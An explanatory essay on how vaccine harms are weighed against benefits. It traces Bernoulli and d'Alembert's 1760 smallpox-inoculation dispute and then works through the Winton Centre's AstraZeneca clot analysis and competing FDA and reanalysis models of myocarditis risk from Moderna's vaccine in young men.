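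The CDC's alarms do not show that its method works. Fung observes that the ratios flagged almost everything, partly because the agency tested many vaccine-illness pairs without setting a stricter threshold. Of the three conditions, only myocarditis has a firmly established link with mRNA vaccines. Szarfman's longer list needs the same caution, because correcting for masking makes a method more sensitive but cannot show which signals are causal. *The BMJ Is Once Again Providing Fuel for Anti-Vaccine Influencers* (vaxopedia.org, 2026), a partisan reply, argues that several of her signals, including sudden cardiac death, have turned out to be false.

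The vaccinologist Helen Petousis-Harris, quoted in *Possible flaws found in early US COVID vaccine safety monitoring* (Tribe, 2026), says that researchers did identify myocarditis during 2021 through other uses of VAERS and through separate safety systems. She also thinks that any attempt to discourage scientists from testing alternatives deserves serious scrutiny. Israel reported cases in April 2021, and the US label carried a warning by the end of June. According to the blog, few young Americans had received the vaccine before March or April, so any method would have had little to detect earlier.

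A working method might therefore have led to the American warning some weeks earlier. That could have mattered, because people aged 12 to 29 had received 22 million second doses by 11 June, and the risk is highest after the second dose. The more serious criticism is that officials meanwhile cited the lack of signals to doctors and the public as evidence of safety, although the FDA's method would probably have shown no signal for myocarditis whether or not the vaccines caused it.

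## Comparing expected gains and losses: the smallpox dispute of 1760

To decide whether to have a vaccine, a person needs to know how much harm it prevents as well as how much it causes. The usual method is to multiply each harm by its probability and compare the totals. In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli used a version of this method to argue for inoculation against smallpox. The French mathematician Jean d'Alembert replied with objections that apply to almost any such calculation.

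### The expected-harm rule

The expected harm of a vaccine is the probability of a side effect multiplied by how bad it is. The rule is to accept the vaccine when:

risk of vaccine harm × its badness < chance of infection × effectiveness × expected badness of infection

- The risk of vaccine harm is the attributable risk over the whole course of doses.
- The chance of infection is the chance that this person, if unvaccinated, would catch the disease during the time the vaccine protects.
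- Effectiveness is the share of those infections that the vaccine prevents, from 0 to 1.
- The expected badness of infection is an average over mild, severe and fatal cases, each weighted by how often it occurs.

Dividing the right-hand side by the severity of the vaccine's side effect gives the break-even risk. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of infection, the vaccine prevents half of infections, and one infection in 500 does as much damage as the side effect, while the rest do none. The break-even risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 1/500, or 1 in 10,000. A vaccine that harms 1 in 100,000 people would then cause a tenth as much expected harm as it prevents.

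Using the rule means assuming that both harms can be measured on one scale of badness, that their probabilities are known, and that the vaccine doesn't make the infections it fails to prevent any milder or worse. It also means ignoring harm to other people. A harm next week must be treated as equal to the same harm in thirty years, and a death caused by the vaccine as equal to a death caused by the disease. A 1 in 100 chance of death must be treated as exactly ten times as bad as a 1 in 1,000 chance. In *Sur deux mémoires de d'Alembert* (1761), the philosopher Diderot stated the general principle of multiplying the gain or loss from each event by its probability. He called the calculus of probabilities "the physico-mathematical science of life".

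### Bernoulli's model

Smallpox in eighteenth-century Europe was mainly a disease of children. To inoculate someone, a doctor put matter from a smallpox pustule into a cut in the skin. The patient usually had a mild case and was immune for life, but some died, and the inoculated could infect others. (Edward Jenner's much safer vaccine, made from cowpox, came only in the 1790s.)

Bernoulli concluded from the records of several cities that smallpox killed about one in eight of the people it infected and caused about one in 13 of all deaths. In his memoir, reprinted with a modern commentary as *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004), he calculated how 1,300 newborns would fare with and without the disease. Nobody had recorded how the danger changed with age, so he assumed that, at every age, one in eight people who had not yet had smallpox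 would catch it each year and one in eight of those infected would die. He took his figures for overall survival from a table that the astronomer Edmond Halley had drawn up for the city of Breslau.

In Bernoulli's calculation, the number of children who are alive and have not had smallpox falls from 1,300 to 896 in the first year of life. The average over the year is 1,098. About one in eight of these, or 137 children, catch the disease, and about one in eight of those, or 17, die of it. Without smallpox, 1,017 children would reach their first birthday instead of 1,000. The extra 17 could still die of something else, so Bernoulli applied the death rate from other causes to the larger group and repeated the calculation for each later year.

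He also found a formula that gives almost the same answer for any age x:

survivors without smallpox = survivors with smallpox ÷ [1 − (1 − e^(−x/8)) / 8]

The constant e is about 2.718, and e^(−x/8) is the chance of escaping smallpox infection up to age x. Everyone else catches it and an eighth of them die, so the expression in square brackets is the share of people whom smallpox does not kill by that age. At age 16 this share is 0.892. Halley's table has 622 survivors at that age, so without smallpox there would be 697.

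In Bernoulli's table, smallpox kills 98 of 1,300 children by age 24. That is about one in 13, the same share as in the burial records, which is some evidence that his assumptions were reasonable overall. Without smallpox, 644 would reach 25 instead of 565, and life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months. This gain of three years is an average over all the children, of whom about one in 13 would live some 40 years longer and the rest would gain nothing.

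### The break-even risk of inoculation

Bernoulli then asked how deadly inoculation would have to be to cancel the gain. In his tables the 1,300 children live 34,605 years between them with smallpox and 38,706 without it. If inoculation at birth killed a share r of the children and protected the others completely, they would live 38,706 × (1 − r) years. This equals 34,605 when:

r = 1 − 34,605 / 38,706 = 10.6%

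The break-even risk was therefore about 11%, or 100 deaths in 943 inoculations. That is 21 times the actual risk Bernoulli assumed, 1 in 200, which he considered the very worst case. At that assumed risk, inoculation deaths would take less than two months off average life.

The expected-harm rule gives the same result. In Bernoulli's model, about 62% of newborns eventually catch smallpox, since most of the others die of something else first. An infection shortens life by an average of 5.1 years, because one in eight infected people dies and loses about 40 years. A newborn killed by inoculation loses 29.8 years, the average for all babies. If inoculation is fully effective, the break-even risk is 0.62 × 5.1 / 29.8, or 10.6%. Counting deaths alone would give 7.8%. Counting years gives a higher figure because a typical smallpox victim had already survived infancy, when children were most likely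 to die, and so had more years to lose than a newborn.

Bernoulli's figures were uncertain, but they favoured inoculation by a wide margin. A respected doctor in Basel told him that scarcely one patient in 20 had died in the epidemic then under way. At that rate, the break-even risk would be about 4%. His "very worst case" for inoculation was too optimistic. The historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz reports in *Comment sommes-nous devenus modernes* that 6 of 286 people inoculated in Boston during the 1721 epidemic died, or 1 in 48. Even with both of these less favourable numbers, inoculation is still the better choice, but the break-even risk is only about twice the risk of inoculation.

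### Coincidental deaths and fourteen inoculations

Bernoulli, in *Reflexions sur les avantages de l'inoculation*, an article for general readers published in June 1760, added two arguments that needed less mathematics.

Bernoulli first questioned whether inoculation killed anyone at all. He wrote that about 700 of 20,000 four-year-olds die in a year, or some 60 a month. If the illness caused by inoculation lasts a month, about 1 in 333 inoculated children would die in that month anyway. (The English translation has "1 out of 133", which does not fit the other figures.) If it lasts 15 days, the figure would be about 1 in 660. A London hospital had reported one death per 593 inoculations, so he thought inoculation might cause no deaths beyond the background rate.

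He was right to ask for a comparison, but this one made inoculation look too safe. The London patients were of all ages, and Bernoulli admitted that each age needed its own estimate. Doctors also avoided inoculating sickly children, so those they did inoculate probably had a lower background rate than four-year-olds as a whole. In Boston the death rate was far above any plausible background rate, although some of the dead may have caught smallpox naturally just before their inoculation.

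His other argument was a thought experiment. Suppose that fourteen equally deadly kinds of disease cause all deaths, that an inoculation exists against each, and that every inoculation kills one person in 100. The share of people who survive all fourteen is:

0.99¹⁴ = 0.87

Thirteen in 100 would die, about half as many as ordinary diseases then killed in the first year of life alone. The other 87 would live without illness to the limit of old age. Bernoulli thought that any sensible person would accept all fourteen inoculations, and that anyone who did would have no reason to refuse the one against smallpox.

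That last step doesn't quite follow. A person might accept fourteen small risks to be free of all disease but refuse one that leaves thirteen deadly diseases in place. Bernoulli handled this better in the memoir than in the article, because in the memoir he calculated the value of protection against smallpox when people still died of other causes. By those figures, a 1% risk is still far below the break-even point.

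### D'Alembert's reply

D'Alembert criticised Bernoulli's work before the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1760. He later set out his case for general readers in the fifth volume of his essays (d'Alembert, *Mélanges de littérature, d'histoire, et de philosophie*, 1767). He favoured inoculation but thought its supporters had defended it badly.

D'Alembert also doubted that smallpox was equally common and equally deadly at every age, as Bernoulli had assumed. He pointed out an odd result for the ninth year of life, when Bernoulli's table has smallpox killing two-thirds as many children as all other diseases combined. Later records support his doubts. *Daniel Bernoulli's epidemiological model revisited* (Dietz and Heesterbeek, 2002) estimates from deaths in The Hague and cases in Verona that the risk of infection peaked at about age seven and that the disease was least deadly at about 15.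 But the total loss of life depends mostly on how many people smallpox killed and how young they were, and Bernoulli had both roughly right. D'Alembert also proposed a method that needs no assumptions about infection, only a record of deaths by age and cause. Researchers have since used it for cancer and heart disease.

Bernoulli was furious. In an April 1768 letter to the mathematician Leonhard Euler, which Dietz and Heesterbeek print, he complained about d'Alembert's "enormous platitudes" and said he had long since stopped reading him. He had added a reply to his memoir in 1765, but the passage Dietz and Heesterbeek quote deals with a side issue, the number of living people who had never had smallpox. His best answers to the deeper objections are in his original tables.

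### A danger this month against years at the end of life

Supporters of inoculation often said that natural smallpox killed one person in seven or eight while inoculation killed one in 300, which made smallpox forty times as dangerous. D'Alembert objected that the first risk was spread over a lifetime and the second over a few weeks.

D'Alembert saw that this objection could be taken too far. In Bernoulli's model, a person who has not had smallpox has a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it in the next year, or about 1 in 768 in the next month. Because the monthly risk is lower than the 1 in 200 risk of inoculation, comparing the two would favor waiting every month. But as he noted, a person who waits faces the risk of smallpox again each month, while the risk of inoculation is run only once. On these figures, the total risk from waiting overtakes the risk from inoculation in about four months.

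D'Alembert's main example was a man of 30. By Bernoulli's method, such a man could expect to live another 24 years and 4 months without inoculation and 27 years with it. D'Alembert compared him to a gambler who takes a 1 in 200 chance of losing his whole fortune today in the hope of adding a small sum to it many years later. The man risks his life in his prime for an extra 2 years and 8 months after the age of 54, when he will be less able to enjoy them.

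This picture of the benefit is misleading, because the 2 years and 8 months is an average, not time added to every man's life at 54. A few men who would have died of smallpox at 31 or 40 live on, some for decades, and the others gain nothing. The gains start within months. They may come more slowly at 30 than Bernoulli's model implies, because he defended his constant risk of infection only up to about age 20. D'Alembert cited doctors who thought people were ten times as prone to smallpox in the first ten years of life as later. If the man's risk is a tenth of Bernoulli's figure, waiting becomes more dangerous than inoculation after a little over three years. Children faced the danger much sooner. In Bernoulli's table, half of all smallpox deaths occur by the age of four and a half.

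D'Alembert's underlying point was that people care when a harm occurs. Economists allow for this with time discounting, which counts each later year for a fixed percentage less than the one before. Repeating Bernoulli's calculation for newborns with a discount rate of 3% a year lowers the break-even risk from 10.6% to about 9%. At 10% a year, which makes a year of life at 25 worth less than a tenth of a year now, the break-even risk is still about 7%. Discounting at any ordinary rate makes little difference because smallpox killed so many of its victims early.

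However, d'Alembert thought that people reasonably felt a special dread of dying this month, which a constant discount rate cannot represent. He put the comparison in symbols in *On the Duration of Life* (1768). If a is the number of years a person can expect to live, c the number that inoculation adds and 1/n the risk of dying from it, the choice is between a loss of a/n now and a gain of c later. He argued that the loss should count for more because it comes so soon, and the gain for less because it comes late. He admitted that he could only guess by how much. For the man of 30, a/n is about six weeks and c is 2 years and 8 months, so the adjustments would together have to exceed a factor of 20 before refusal made sense. Someone may feel that strongly about the next month, but he would then have to refuse many other things, including most of the surgery of the time.

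D'Alembert also looked for a risk of inoculation low enough that nobody would need to weigh immediate danger against later benefit. Smallpox killed about 1,400 people a year in Paris, whose population he put at 700,000. He assumed that at most half of the inhabitants had never had the disease. If so, it killed at least one in 3,000 of them every month. If doctors could reduce the risk of inoculation to that level, he wrote, nobody should fear it, because it would be no more dangerous than waiting a single month, and the protection would last for life.

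This break-even risk is about 300 times lower than Bernoulli's. It may be too low even by d'Alembert's own principle, because Bernoulli estimated that only about 107,000 Parisians had never had smallpox, which would make their monthly risk about 1 in 900. The real risk of inoculation was probably between the two men's break-even risks, so a person's verdict on inoculation depended on how much extra weight they gave to an immediate death.

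### Quality-adjusted life years

D'Alembert also objected that Bernoulli counted every year of life equally. He described the illnesses of old age as a kind of death in advance, and thought the years gained through inoculation should count for less if people spent them in poor health.

Health economists now make this adjustment with the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. A year in full health counts as 1 and a year in a state no better than death as 0. To find the weight for a condition, researchers may ask people how many healthy years they would consider equal to ten years with it. If the answer for blindness is six, the weight is 0.6, and someone who lives 40 years after going blind has 24 QALYs instead of 40.

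If all of the added time comes in old age, as d'Alembert supposed, and each year of it is worth half a healthy one, the gain for the man of 30 shrinks from 2 years and 8 months to 1 year and 4 months. Discounting this gain at 3% a year over the 24 years until it begins reduces it to about eight months. That is still five times the six weeks lost through the risk of inoculation, even with no discount on the loss.

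Bernoulli's tables omit the harm smallpox did to survivors, many of whom were scarred and some of whom were left blind or deaf. In his article for general readers, he said that such after-effects were extremely rare following inoculation. Counting this harm to survivors in QALYs would also strengthen the case for inoculation.

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) let an analyst put death, blindness and a week of fever on a single scale, which the expected-harm rule requires. But the weights given to each condition depend on whom researchers ask, and people who live with a disability often rate their lives higher than healthy people expect. A simple total also treats 40 extra years for one person as equal to one extra year for each of 40 people. Better measurement of health will not settle whether those outcomes are equally good, because that is a question about fairness.

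### Equal averages and unequal prospects

In the same essay on the duration of life, d'Alembert asked readers to compare a person certain to live exactly 50 more years with one who has an even chance of dying within the hour or living 100 more years. Both can expect 50 years on average, but hardly anyone would be indifferent between the two prospects. He also imagined a lottery that kills half the players at once and lets the others live for 1,000 years. Players would live 500 years on average, but he doubted that anyone would buy a ticket.

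These examples show that average lifespan is an incomplete guide to choice. The standard answer is to replace years with their value to the person, called utility, and to compare expected utility. If 100 years are worth only one and a half times as much as 50, the even gamble is worth 0.75 of the certain 50 years, and refusing it is rational. Bernoulli had reasoned similarly about money in a 1738 paper on the measurement of risk, where he argued that an extra coin is worth less to a rich man than to a poor one. But in 1760 he counted every year of life equally.

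D'Alembert made a similar complaint about money in *Extracts of Letters on the Calculus of Probabilities* (1768). He would rather have a 1 in 2 chance of 1,000 écus than a 1 in 2,000 chance of a million, although each is worth 500 écus on average. Expected utility can explain this preference too, if a million écus were worth less than 1,000 times as much to him as 1,000 écus. He instead blamed the rules of probability, which he did not always understand. According to *Jean Le Rond d'Alembert on Probability and Statistics*, an online guide to his writings, he gave the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses as 2/3 instead of 3/4. His examples about lifespan do not depend on that mistake.

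D'Alembert posed a harder case for the defenders of inoculation to answer. In his hypothetical world, people can live to 100 and smallpox is the only fatal disease, killing the same number at every age, so the average lifespan is 50 years. Inoculation at birth kills one child in five, but all the others live to 100, which raises the average to 80. He doubted that anyone would accept such an inoculation for themselves or their children.

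Expected utility alone gives little support for refusing inoculation. Even without inoculation, a fifth of the people in this world die before they are 20. If the value of a life grows as some power of its length, refusing is rational only for someone who values 100 years of life less than about 1.2 times as much as 50. Few people value their later decades so little. Someone could still refuse because they are more averse to risk than expected utility allows, or because the death would result from their own decision, but these reasons need a separate defence.

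Real inoculation was much less of a gamble. At Bernoulli's assumed risk of 1 in 200, his tables give these numbers of survivors out of 1,300 births:

| Age | With smallpox | Inoculated, 1 in 200 die | Inoculated, 100 in 943 die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,012 | 909 |
| 2 | 855 | 877 | 788 |
| 15 | 628 | 701 | 630 |
| 25 | 565 | 641 | 576 |

If inoculation kills 1 in 200, more inoculated than uninoculated children are alive at every age from about four months onwards. Anyone who prefers a longer life to a shorter one should therefore accept inoculation, however little they value the later years, unless they place enormous weight on those first few months. Bernoulli published the numbers alive at each age as well as the average lifespan, so he had already supplied most of the answer to this objection.

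D'Alembert's objection succeeds in the break-even case, shown in the last column. Average life is the same with or without inoculation, but inoculation kills more than one child in ten at once, and the inoculated group does not have as many survivors as the other group until about age 15. A parent could reasonably refuse at a risk well below 10.6%.

### The interest of the state and of the individual

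Bernoulli thought the state should favour inoculation even at the break-even risk. All the extra deaths would be among infants, whom he described as "useless to the State", and the country would have more adults. He estimated that without smallpox, 200,000 people in France would reach their seventeenth year annually instead of 175,000. In his popular article, he added that society loses everything it has spent on a child who dies before 16.

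D'Alembert replied that only the number of citizens matters to a state, whereas each citizen cares most about his or her own survival. A policy that lengthens the average life by a few days but kills one person in ten might suit the state, but he called it a political chimera because no citizen would agree to it. He also denied that a government could force anyone to risk death from inoculation. In his view, citizens owed the state their lives only in the most pressing need, such as its defence.

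Bernoulli answered that the two interests coincide, and that princes and fathers alike should favour inoculation. At a risk of 1 in 200 this is largely true, because inoculation improves each child's own prospects. The interests diverge when the risk approaches break-even, or when officials count citizens' usefulness instead of their years of life. Bernoulli counted usefulness in his remarks about infants, and neither expected utility nor QALYs can justify those remarks to a child's parents.

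The expected-harm rule leaves out contagion, which also separates inoculation from vaccines that people cannot pass on. An inoculated person could give smallpox to neighbours who had not agreed to any risk. Fressoz quotes a French opponent who complained in 1763 that this sacrificed the public to the individual, and several French cities banned inoculation within their walls. According to the commentary in Bernoulli and Blower, Bernoulli calculated that if everyone were inoculated, inoculated people would spread smallpox only a thirty-second as much as it spread naturally. His figure does not cover the period when the rich were inoculated and the poor were not. A vaccine that people cannot pass on usually benefits others. In Dietz and Heesterbeek's version of the model, which ignores spread from the inoculated, smallpox dies out once about 80% of people are immune, so the remaining 20% are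 safe without taking any risk themselves.

Some supporters defended inoculation as fair because nobody chose who would die and each person accepted the same small risk in return for greater safety. Fressoz points out that most of those inoculated were children, who had not accepted the risk themselves, and that some parents had an inheritance or a dowry in mind. Inoculation remained rare in France. By 1758, after four years of campaigning, fewer than 100 people had been inoculated in Paris, and ten years later the total for the whole country was little more than 1,000.

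## How age, prevalence and assumptions change the balance

Most children in Bernoulli's time would face smallpox sooner or later, so a single break-even risk could apply to nearly all of them. But the chance of catching COVID-19 rose and fell within weeks, and the chance of dying from it was hundreds of times higher in old age than in youth. The same vaccine could be clearly worth having for one person and doubtful for another, and either judgement could change within a month.

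### The Winton Centre's comparison

By 31 March 2021, Britain's medicines regulator had received 79 reports of clots with low platelets after 20.2 million doses of AstraZeneca's vaccine, and 19 of the patients had died. The reports amounted to roughly one case in 250,000 doses, according to *What's going on with the AstraZeneca vaccine?* (2021) by the fact-checking charity Full Fact. A week later the Winton Centre, a Cambridge University group that specialised in explaining risk, compared the clots with the vaccine's benefits in *Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine* (2021).

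Because these clots are life-threatening, the group looked for a benefit of similar gravity and chose admissions to intensive care (ICU). It took the daily rate of new infections from a national survey, estimated how many infected people of each age would need intensive care, and assumed that the vaccine would prevent 80% of those admissions over 16 weeks. For the harm, it used the regulator's clot reports, smoothed across age groups because each group had so few cases. It repeated the calculation for three levels of infection: 2 new infections per 10,000 people a day (roughly Britain in March 2021), 6 (February) and 20 (the peak of the second wave). The Winton Centre's results per 100,000 people vaccinated were:

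| Age | Clots caused | ICU admissions prevented, low exposure | Medium exposure | High exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 30–39 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 24.9 |
| 40–49 | 0.5 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 51.5 |
| 50–59 | 0.4 | 10.5 | 31.0 | 95.6 |
| 60–69 | 0.2 | 14.1 | 41.3 | 127.7 |
| 70–79 | 0.2 | 9.1 | 26.7 | not given |

When exposure to the virus was low, people in their twenties were the only age group in which the vaccine caused more clots than it prevented ICU admissions. Among people in their sixties, it prevented about 70 admissions for every clot it caused. Clots became rarer with age while severe COVID-19 became more common, so the ratio of benefit to harm rose almost a hundredfold from the twenties to the sixties.

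Doctors probably sent fewer frail patients aged 70 to 79 to intensive care, so the smaller benefit at that age does not mean that the disease was milder. A count of deaths would have kept rising with age.

### The break-even point for people in their twenties

These figures follow from the expected-harm rule, with one clot counted as exactly as bad as one ICU admission. At 2 infections per 10,000 a day, a person's chance of catching the virus within 16 weeks is about 2.2%. The table implies that about one infection in 2,300 put someone in their twenties in intensive care, compared with one in 126 for people in their sixties. For the younger group:

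0.022 × 0.8 × 1/2,300 = about 0.8 per 100,000

The benefit grows almost in proportion to the infection rate and to the length of protection, while the clot risk occurs once, soon after the dose. A person in their twenties therefore breaks even at either of these points:

infection rate = 2 × 1.1 / 0.8 = 2.75 per 10,000 a day, over 16 weeks

length of protection = 16 × 1.1 / 0.8 = 22 weeks, at 2 per 10,000 a day

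Both answers are approximate because the 0.8 is rounded. The columns for medium and high exposure imply that the unrounded value was nearer 0.76, which would move the break-even points to 2.9 infections and 23 weeks. By the same arithmetic, a person in their sixties broke even after less than two days of protection.

The clot estimate introduced more error than the rounding. By June the British count had reached 390 cases, or about 1.6 per 100,000 first doses. That was four times the rate in the April reports, partly because doctors had learned to recognise the condition and delayed reports had come in. If the true risk for people in their twenties was only double the April figure, infections would have had to be as common as they were in February for the vaccine's benefits to equal its risks.

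Infections were meanwhile falling. The Winton Centre's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021), published on 6 May, added a "very low" level of 0.6 infections per 10,000 people a day, roughly the British rate at the time. At that level, even with the April clot figures, the vaccine would have prevented almost exactly as many ICU admissions among people in their thirties over 16 weeks as it caused clots. In February, the same vaccine had prevented ten times as many ICU admissions in the same age group as it caused clots.

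### Omitted benefits and alternative vaccines

The Winton Centre acknowledged that it did not count ordinary hospital stays, long COVID (symptoms that last for months), infections passed to other people or protection after the sixteenth week. Including any of these would favour the vaccine. Because it used averages for each age, its figures understate the benefit for people with an underlying illness and slightly overstate it for healthy people. Men over 40 gained more than women of the same age, because COVID-19 was more dangerous to men and clot rates did not clearly differ by sex.

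Counting one clot as equal to one ICU admission may have made the vaccine look somewhat too good for people in their twenties. About a quarter of the reported clots were fatal, and a young adult in intensive care with COVID-19 was probably less likely to die.

The table compares AstraZeneca's vaccine with no vaccine, but by April 2021 many people could hope for a different one. Suppose another vaccine protects equally well and doesn't cause clots. If it is available today, it is the better choice at any age. If it will be available only later, the person must weigh the clot risk against the risk of falling seriously ill with COVID-19 while waiting. At the March infection rate, someone in their twenties could wait about 22 weeks before the COVID-19 risk exceeded the clot risk. At the winter peak, they could have waited between two and three weeks. Someone in their sixties could wait only a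 day or two, even at the March rate.

This explains why British advisers could call AstraZeneca's vaccine safe to use and still prefer that healthy adults under 30 be offered an alternative where one was available. They said people in this group could still choose AstraZeneca's vaccine to gain protection sooner. The alternatives, Pfizer's and Moderna's mRNA vaccines, had a rare side effect of their own.

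### The FDA's model of Moderna's vaccine

In January 2022 the FDA gave full approval to Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine for adults. Its staff had modelled the benefits and risks for men, who are more prone than women to heart inflammation after an mRNA vaccine, with the highest risk at ages 18 to 25. *Benefit-Risk Assessment of COVID-19 Vaccine, mRNA (mRNA-1273)* (Yogurtcu, Funk and colleagues, 2022) describes the model. For a million men aged 18 to 25 who received two doses, the model compared hospital admissions for COVID-19 over the next five months with admissions for myocarditis or pericarditis.

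In the last week of December 2021, as the contagious Omicron variant spread, hospitals were admitting 4.35 of every 100,000 unvaccinated men a day with COVID-19. The FDA assumed that this would continue for five months, which gives about 6,619 admissions per million. It also assumed that vaccination prevented 72% of them:

6,619 × 0.72 = 4,766 admissions prevented

Insurance records suggested that the second dose caused 128 cases of heart inflammation per million men, and 86% of such patients went to hospital:

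128 × 0.86 = 110 admissions caused

By this count, the vaccine prevented 43 admissions for each one it caused. The FDA also expected it to prevent 82,484 cases of COVID-19, 1,144 ICU admissions and 51 deaths, and to cause no ICU admissions or deaths.

The agency then varied the infection rate, the vaccine's effectiveness and the rate of heart inflammation one at a time. The vaccine prevented 635 admissions at the lowest infection rate of 2021, and caused 207 at the highest plausible rate of heart inflammation. The FDA did not combine these two unfavourable values, but if it had, the vaccine would still have prevented about three admissions for each one it caused.

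Some of the model's other assumptions favored the vaccine. The FDA used the same hospital admission rate for all men aged 18 to 45, although the risk rises with age. It also ignored protection from earlier infection, which Yogurtcu and colleagues acknowledged could overstate the benefit. FDA reviewers used more cautious figures in the memo that accompanied the approval, with 1,755 admissions prevented and 128 caused.

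### The changes that reverse the result

In *A Reanalysis of the FDA’s Benefit–Risk Assessment of Moderna’s mRNA-1273 COVID Vaccine*, Bourdon, Duriseti and colleagues (2026) kept the FDA's framework and five-month period but replaced most of the inputs, using information available by the third week of January 2022. They concluded that the second dose caused 8% to 52% more hospitalizations among young men than the two doses together prevented. In the scenario they consider most likely, the vaccine prevents 181 hospitalizations per million and causes 250, or 38% more.

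They made four changes to the benefit side. First, they removed incidental admissions, in which a patient who came to hospital for something else tests positive for COVID-19. The CDC director had said that these might be up to 40% of the total. Second, they replaced the FDA's single admission rate with an estimate that 0.14% of men aged 18 to 25 are admitted when infected for the first time.

The FDA's infection rate was also implausible. Its model projected about 275,000 diagnosed cases per million unvaccinated men. The CDC estimated four infections for each diagnosed case, which would mean 1.1 million infections among a million men. Bourdon and colleagues assumed instead that 46% of unvaccinated men who had never had COVID-19 would catch it within the five months.

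Their last change on this side was to assume that 69% of the men had already had the disease. They estimated that an earlier infection reduces the chance of catching the virus again by 45%, and the chance that a new infection leads to hospital by 79%. The combined protection against hospital admission is:

1 − (1 − 0.45) × (1 − 0.79) = 88%

Vaccination raises this to about 95%. For a man with no earlier infection, it raises protection from zero to 77%, so most of the benefit goes to the minority who have not yet had COVID-19.

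Made in this order, the changes reduce the benefit as follows, per million men:

| Cumulative change | Admissions expected without vaccination | Admissions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None (FDA's main scenario) | 6,619 | 4,766 |
| Exclude 40% of admissions as incidental | 3,971 | 2,859 |
| Use the lower hospital risk for men aged 18 to 25 | 1,400 | 1,077 |
| Assume that 46% catch the virus, not 100% | 638 | 491 |
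| Assume that 69% have already had it | 249 | 181 |

The benefit has now shrunk by 96%, but the 181 admissions prevented are still more than the 110 that the FDA attributed to heart inflammation. The result reverses only because the team also more than doubled the estimate of harm, to 250 admissions per million second doses, using pooled data from Ontario, England and the United States.

Restoring the FDA's assumptions one at a time shows how much the conclusion depends on each:

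| FDA assumption restored | Admissions prevented | Admissions caused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 181 | 250 |
| Incidental admissions count | 302 | 250 |
| Higher hospital risk per infection | 513 | 250 |
| Everyone without earlier infection catches the virus | 397 | 250 |
| Nobody has protection from earlier infection | 491 | 250 |
| Lower rate of heart inflammation | 181 | 110 |

The vaccine prevents more admissions than it causes in every row except the first. The balance therefore reverses only with all five changes, although the paper's title mentions only prior infection.

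The range of 8% to 52% spans three scenarios that the team considers plausible, and is not a confidence interval. The 8% comes from assuming that earlier infection protects no better than vaccination does, and the 52% from a lower infection rate. In another of the team's scenarios, everyone without earlier infection catches the virus and the vaccine prevents 464 admissions, well above the number it causes. Including heart inflammation after the first dose would have given a range of 16% to 62%, but the benefit figures omit whatever protection one dose gives, so the team used the lower range as its main result.

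### How well the reanalysis holds up

The share of men who had already had COVID-19 is one of the weaker inputs. The CDC estimated it at 54.9% for ages 18 to 49 at the end of September 2021, and Bourdon and colleagues extrapolated from that to reach 69% in January. At 54.9%, their model estimates that the vaccine would prevent 244 admissions and cause 250. A CDC survey of blood samples later found antibodies from infection in only about 37% of that age group in December 2021. At that level, the vaccine would have prevented about 325 admissions. The blood test misses some old infections, and unvaccinated men had probably caught the virus more often than average, so the true figure for them may lie between these estimates.

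Their estimate of hospital risk is also open to question. They first estimated that 0.22% of infected people aged 18 to 25 would need hospital treatment for COVID-19. They lowered this to 0.14% for men because official figures showed far more admissions among young women. But many young women go to hospital to give birth, and some of them test positive on arrival. If incidental admissions are less common among men, removing 40% of men's admissions as incidental removes too many. At 0.22%, the model gives about 280 admissions prevented, and the vaccine's benefits outweigh its harms. The team defends 0.14% with data from Ontario and Connecticut, which suggest that the rate was about that low for both sexes combined.

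The estimate of 250 admissions for heart inflammation rests on 107 cases in four datasets. Allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be between about 200 and 300. *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study* (Karlstad, Hovi and colleagues, 2022), which covered 23 million residents, found 184 excess myocarditis cases per million second doses among men aged 16 to 24. That would almost equal the 181 admissions prevented, though it does not include pericarditis. The FDA's figure of 110 was probably too low. It came from insurance databases whose individual estimates ranged from 35 to 256 cases per million.

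The best evidence for the reanalysis comes from later hospital records. Using Ontario data for January to May 2022, the team estimated that vaccination prevented 152 admissions per million people aged 18 to 25. After adjusting for Americans' poorer health and other differences, they estimated that it prevented at most 214 per million among American men of that age. The FDA's most pessimistic scenario had 635, about three times as many. The team's estimate depends on those adjustments, but it doesn't rely on a forecast of the infection rate.

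*Increased risk of myocarditis and pericarditis*, a study of 9.2 million people in Lombardy, Italy, up to November 2021, reached a similar result using a different method. It found that among men aged 16 to 19 who received Moderna's vaccine, the vaccine caused heart inflammation in 139 per million (one in 7,213) and prevented severe COVID-19 in 106 per million (one in 9,471). In contrast, EMA (2022), a European study, suggested a favourable balance. It found more myocarditis in men under 40 after Moderna's vaccine, but also found that vaccination prevented substantial numbers of hospital admissions. However, its age group is much wider, and a favourable balance at 35 is weak evidence about the balance at 18.

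Both the FDA's model and the reanalysis come from interested parties. The FDA's authors were evaluating a vaccine that their agency was about to approve, and one of them, Peter Marks, directed the centre responsible for the decision. The advocacy group Restore Childhood says in *The Study Nobody Wanted to Fund, So We Did* that it paid for the reanalysis and that Ram Duriseti, one of the authors, sits on its board. That is a reason to check both sets of inputs, and doing so suggests that the FDA overstated the benefit by a large factor. It is much less certain whether the vaccine caused more admissions than it prevented, because plausible changes to a single input can reverse the answer.

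### Counting hospital stays as equal

Even if the vaccine did cause more admissions, it may not have caused more harm. The reanalysis counts a stay for heart inflammation and a stay for COVID-19 as equally bad. Bardosh, Krug and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the reanalysis, had made a similar comparison in an earlier paper, *COVID-19 vaccine boosters for young adults*. They expected a booster to cause at least 18.5 serious adverse events for each COVID-19 hospital admission it prevented. In *College vaccine mandates benefitted students and society*, Leo Lam and Taylor Nichols (2023) had already replied that harms and benefits must be of similar severity before anyone compares their numbers. They noted that the serious events reported in Pfizer's trial included a rapid heartbeat and raised liver enzymes, which went away without a hospital stay.

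Their principle is sound, but their comparison goes too far in the other direction. They proposed comparing serious adverse events with all COVID-19 cases prevented, most of which are mild at that age. Trials also use a broad definition of "serious" that includes death and permanent disability, so a fair comparison would depend on which events occurred.

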